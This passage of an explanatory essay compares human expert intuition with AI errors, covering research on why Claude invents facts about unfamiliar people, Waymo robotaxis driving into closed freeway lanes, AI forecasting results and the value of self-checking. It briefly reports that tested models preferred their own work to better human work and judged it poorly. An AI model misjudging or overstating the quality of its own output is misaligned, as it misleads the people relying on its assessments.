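The experiments with riddles and mathematics compare the questions models were asked with the answers they gave. Researchers can also look inside a model for the cause of an error. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, did this to examine why Claude sometimes invents facts about people.

The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that leads the model they studied to decline to answer, and this pattern is on by default. When a question contains a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, another pattern suppresses the default and the model answers. When the name is unfamiliar, the default stays on and the model declines to answer. If the name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person, the familiarity can still suppress the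 default, and the model then gives a plausible but false answer.

The researchers tested this by asking about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, while artificially activating the pattern for known names. The model then produced, fairly consistently, the answer that Batkin played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between familiarity and error, because changing the internal activity changed the answer.

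The finding closely matches a weakness in human experts, whose sense that something is wrong depends largely on whether the case seems unfamiliar. In both the model and the experts, familiarity can suppress doubt without supplying the knowledge needed to justify an answer. But the experiment covered only questions about named people in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. It doesn't show that the same process explains the riddle errors, let alone that a nurse's brain works this way.

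### Robotaxis in closed lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, or 841 fewer, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study in which the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

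These cars have nevertheless repeatedly driven into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo described the first group of incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

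Waymo said the problem may have occurred because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It left the form's separate space for the cause blank.

Only one of the two reasons would clearly be a failure of recognition. A car that doesn't recognise roadworks resembles the airline pilots who knew how to recover from a stall but had trouble recognising an unusual one. If the car recognises the roadworks but swerves into them to avoid something else, it has read the situation correctly but made a bad trade-off.

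It is also unclear whether the roadworks were out of distribution. Waymo's cars have driven so many miles that cones and closure signs are hardly new to them, but the company expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in 2025, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A policy that had learned about cones mostly on city streets might misjudge them at freeway speed, but Waymo has not published what its training covered.

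Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and had updated every car that could drive without a person by June 29. According to NHTSA, the update was meant to make the cars recognise freeway roadworks better, give them higher priority, and slow down if they might be in a construction zone. Slowing down has the same weakness here as it does for the surgeon, because the car must first detect signs of roadworks. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones and to let remote staff help if one got in. Information about planned closures can help even if a car's sensors miss every cone, but it doesn't cover unlisted closures.

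Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight further incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. Overtaking slow vehicles is usually fine, so the car may have applied a familiar response in the wrong setting, but Waymo has not explained why it did this.

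California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the new incidents came after corrective action for those in May. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways elsewhere and issued another recall, covering all 4,488 of its cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company attributed the incidents to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy. So nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the June software failed to fix the old fault or a different fault caused the new incidents.

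Waymo's cars have had a similar problem with school buses. In late 2025 the company updated its software to stop the cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the known violations happened after the company said the fix was in place. The regulator is investigating whether the update failed.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, so these incidents don't add to its crash figures. A system can be much safer than people on average and still handle one uncommon situation badly, just as an auditor can be good with a company's accounts and poor at spotting fraud. To tell whether the cars are worse than people at avoiding closed lanes, researchers would need to know how often human drivers enter them per freeway mile and how many freeway miles the cars drove.

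Seven cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, whereas some of seven human drivers, each with different experience, would probably have noticed the cones. However, the company can pool the experience of all its cars. Its safety committee met the day after the five Phoenix incidents of April 19, and again the day after those of May 18, while the specialist who treated 20 patients a year might need years to notice a change. The committee provided the supervision that Kahneman and Klein had asked for. It noticed the problem quickly, but a lasting remedy was harder to find.

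### First attempts and forecasts

Fire commanders usually act on their first workable idea because they have little time and the idea is usually reasonable. AI models sometimes do the same in work where they have more time and the first idea is less reliable. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, although the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82% when people graded the results against that standard.

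This looks like an expert settling for a satisfactory answer, but the cause may be different. Training may have rewarded models for finishing a task rather than for looking for a better approach. Epoch also tested the models on its own kind of work, which may not be typical.

Forecasting world events is one area where AI may not repeat human failures. Psychologists have long considered it a poor field for intuition, partly because the experts Tetlock studied did so badly. But in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and machines. No AI had won it before. In a separate comparison, on questions from May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems were statistically tied. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question. In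 spring 2025 their lead had been about 20 points.

Each question was about something that hadn't happened yet, so no system could have memorised the answer. But the questions weren't necessarily out of distribution, because elections, price movements and court rulings follow patterns that a system can learn from past cases, and a forecasting system can look up recent news before it answers. It can also work through the odds at length, so its success is weak evidence about quick judgment. The results show that a system trained on the past can deal well with at least some new events, but not how it would do after an upheaval that broke those patterns, or on questions decades ahead, where Kahneman and Klein were most pessimistic.

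### How far the comparison goes

An expert keeps learning at work if the feedback is good, but many AI models keep the same policy, however many questions they answer, until their developers train them again. This is a disadvantage when the world changes, but it also prevents the models from learning false lessons from their own work, as the physician who spread typhoid did. A model can still use a new fact without training if someone includes it in the question or lets the model look it up.

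Models also learn from far more varied material than any person could. Hatano and Inagaki thought variety helped people become adaptive, and the forecasting results are at least consistent with that. But a huge body of text also repeats well-known problems many times, and this repetition can counteract the benefit of variety. In the riddle study, the more thoroughly a model had memorised a riddle, the worse it did on the altered version.

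The cost of thinking again is very different too. In the earlier calculation, where the delay cost two units, further thought was worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake was above 4%. If a language model could check its answer for 0.01 units, and still caught half of all mistakes that would do 100 units of harm, the threshold would be

0.01 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 0.0002

or 0.02%. A model could then check nearly every answer, and wouldn't need a sense of unfamiliarity to prompt it. A surgeon can't stop before every cut, and a robotaxi at freeway speed has little time either. Checking is also useful only if it catches mistakes. A model that changes −1 to 20 has spent its extra reasoning on making the answer worse, and one that favours its own work is a poor judge of it. For the same reason, a second copy of the model may add little, just as a second surgeon with the same training might miss the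 same signs.

The research on people is most useful to AI developers for deciding what to test. One test is to change the cue that a system relies on most, since the skilled fruit buyer lost the most accuracy when that kind of cue changed. Another is to measure confidence separately on familiar-looking cases that need a new answer, because a good overall record can hide errors there. The research also gives a reason to have a differently trained system, or a person, check important decisions.

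The human studies can't show how often an AI system will make these mistakes, or why. Chess players kept looking at the squares involved in a familiar checkmate, but a language model has no eyes, so it may repeat an old answer for a different reason. If the causes differ, a remedy that works for people may not work for a model. Varied practice helped pilots in a simulator, for example, but that isn't evidence that a particular change to a model's training will make it more flexible.

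Developers also need to rely on the analogy less than managers of human experts would, because they can put the same question to a model thousands of times, change one word and compare the answers, without the model remembering earlier attempts. Nobody could have shown the American mortgage managers a thousand variations of the 2005 housing market to see when they would stop buying houses. But developers can test only the changes they think of, and a car on a real road may meet one that nobody included.
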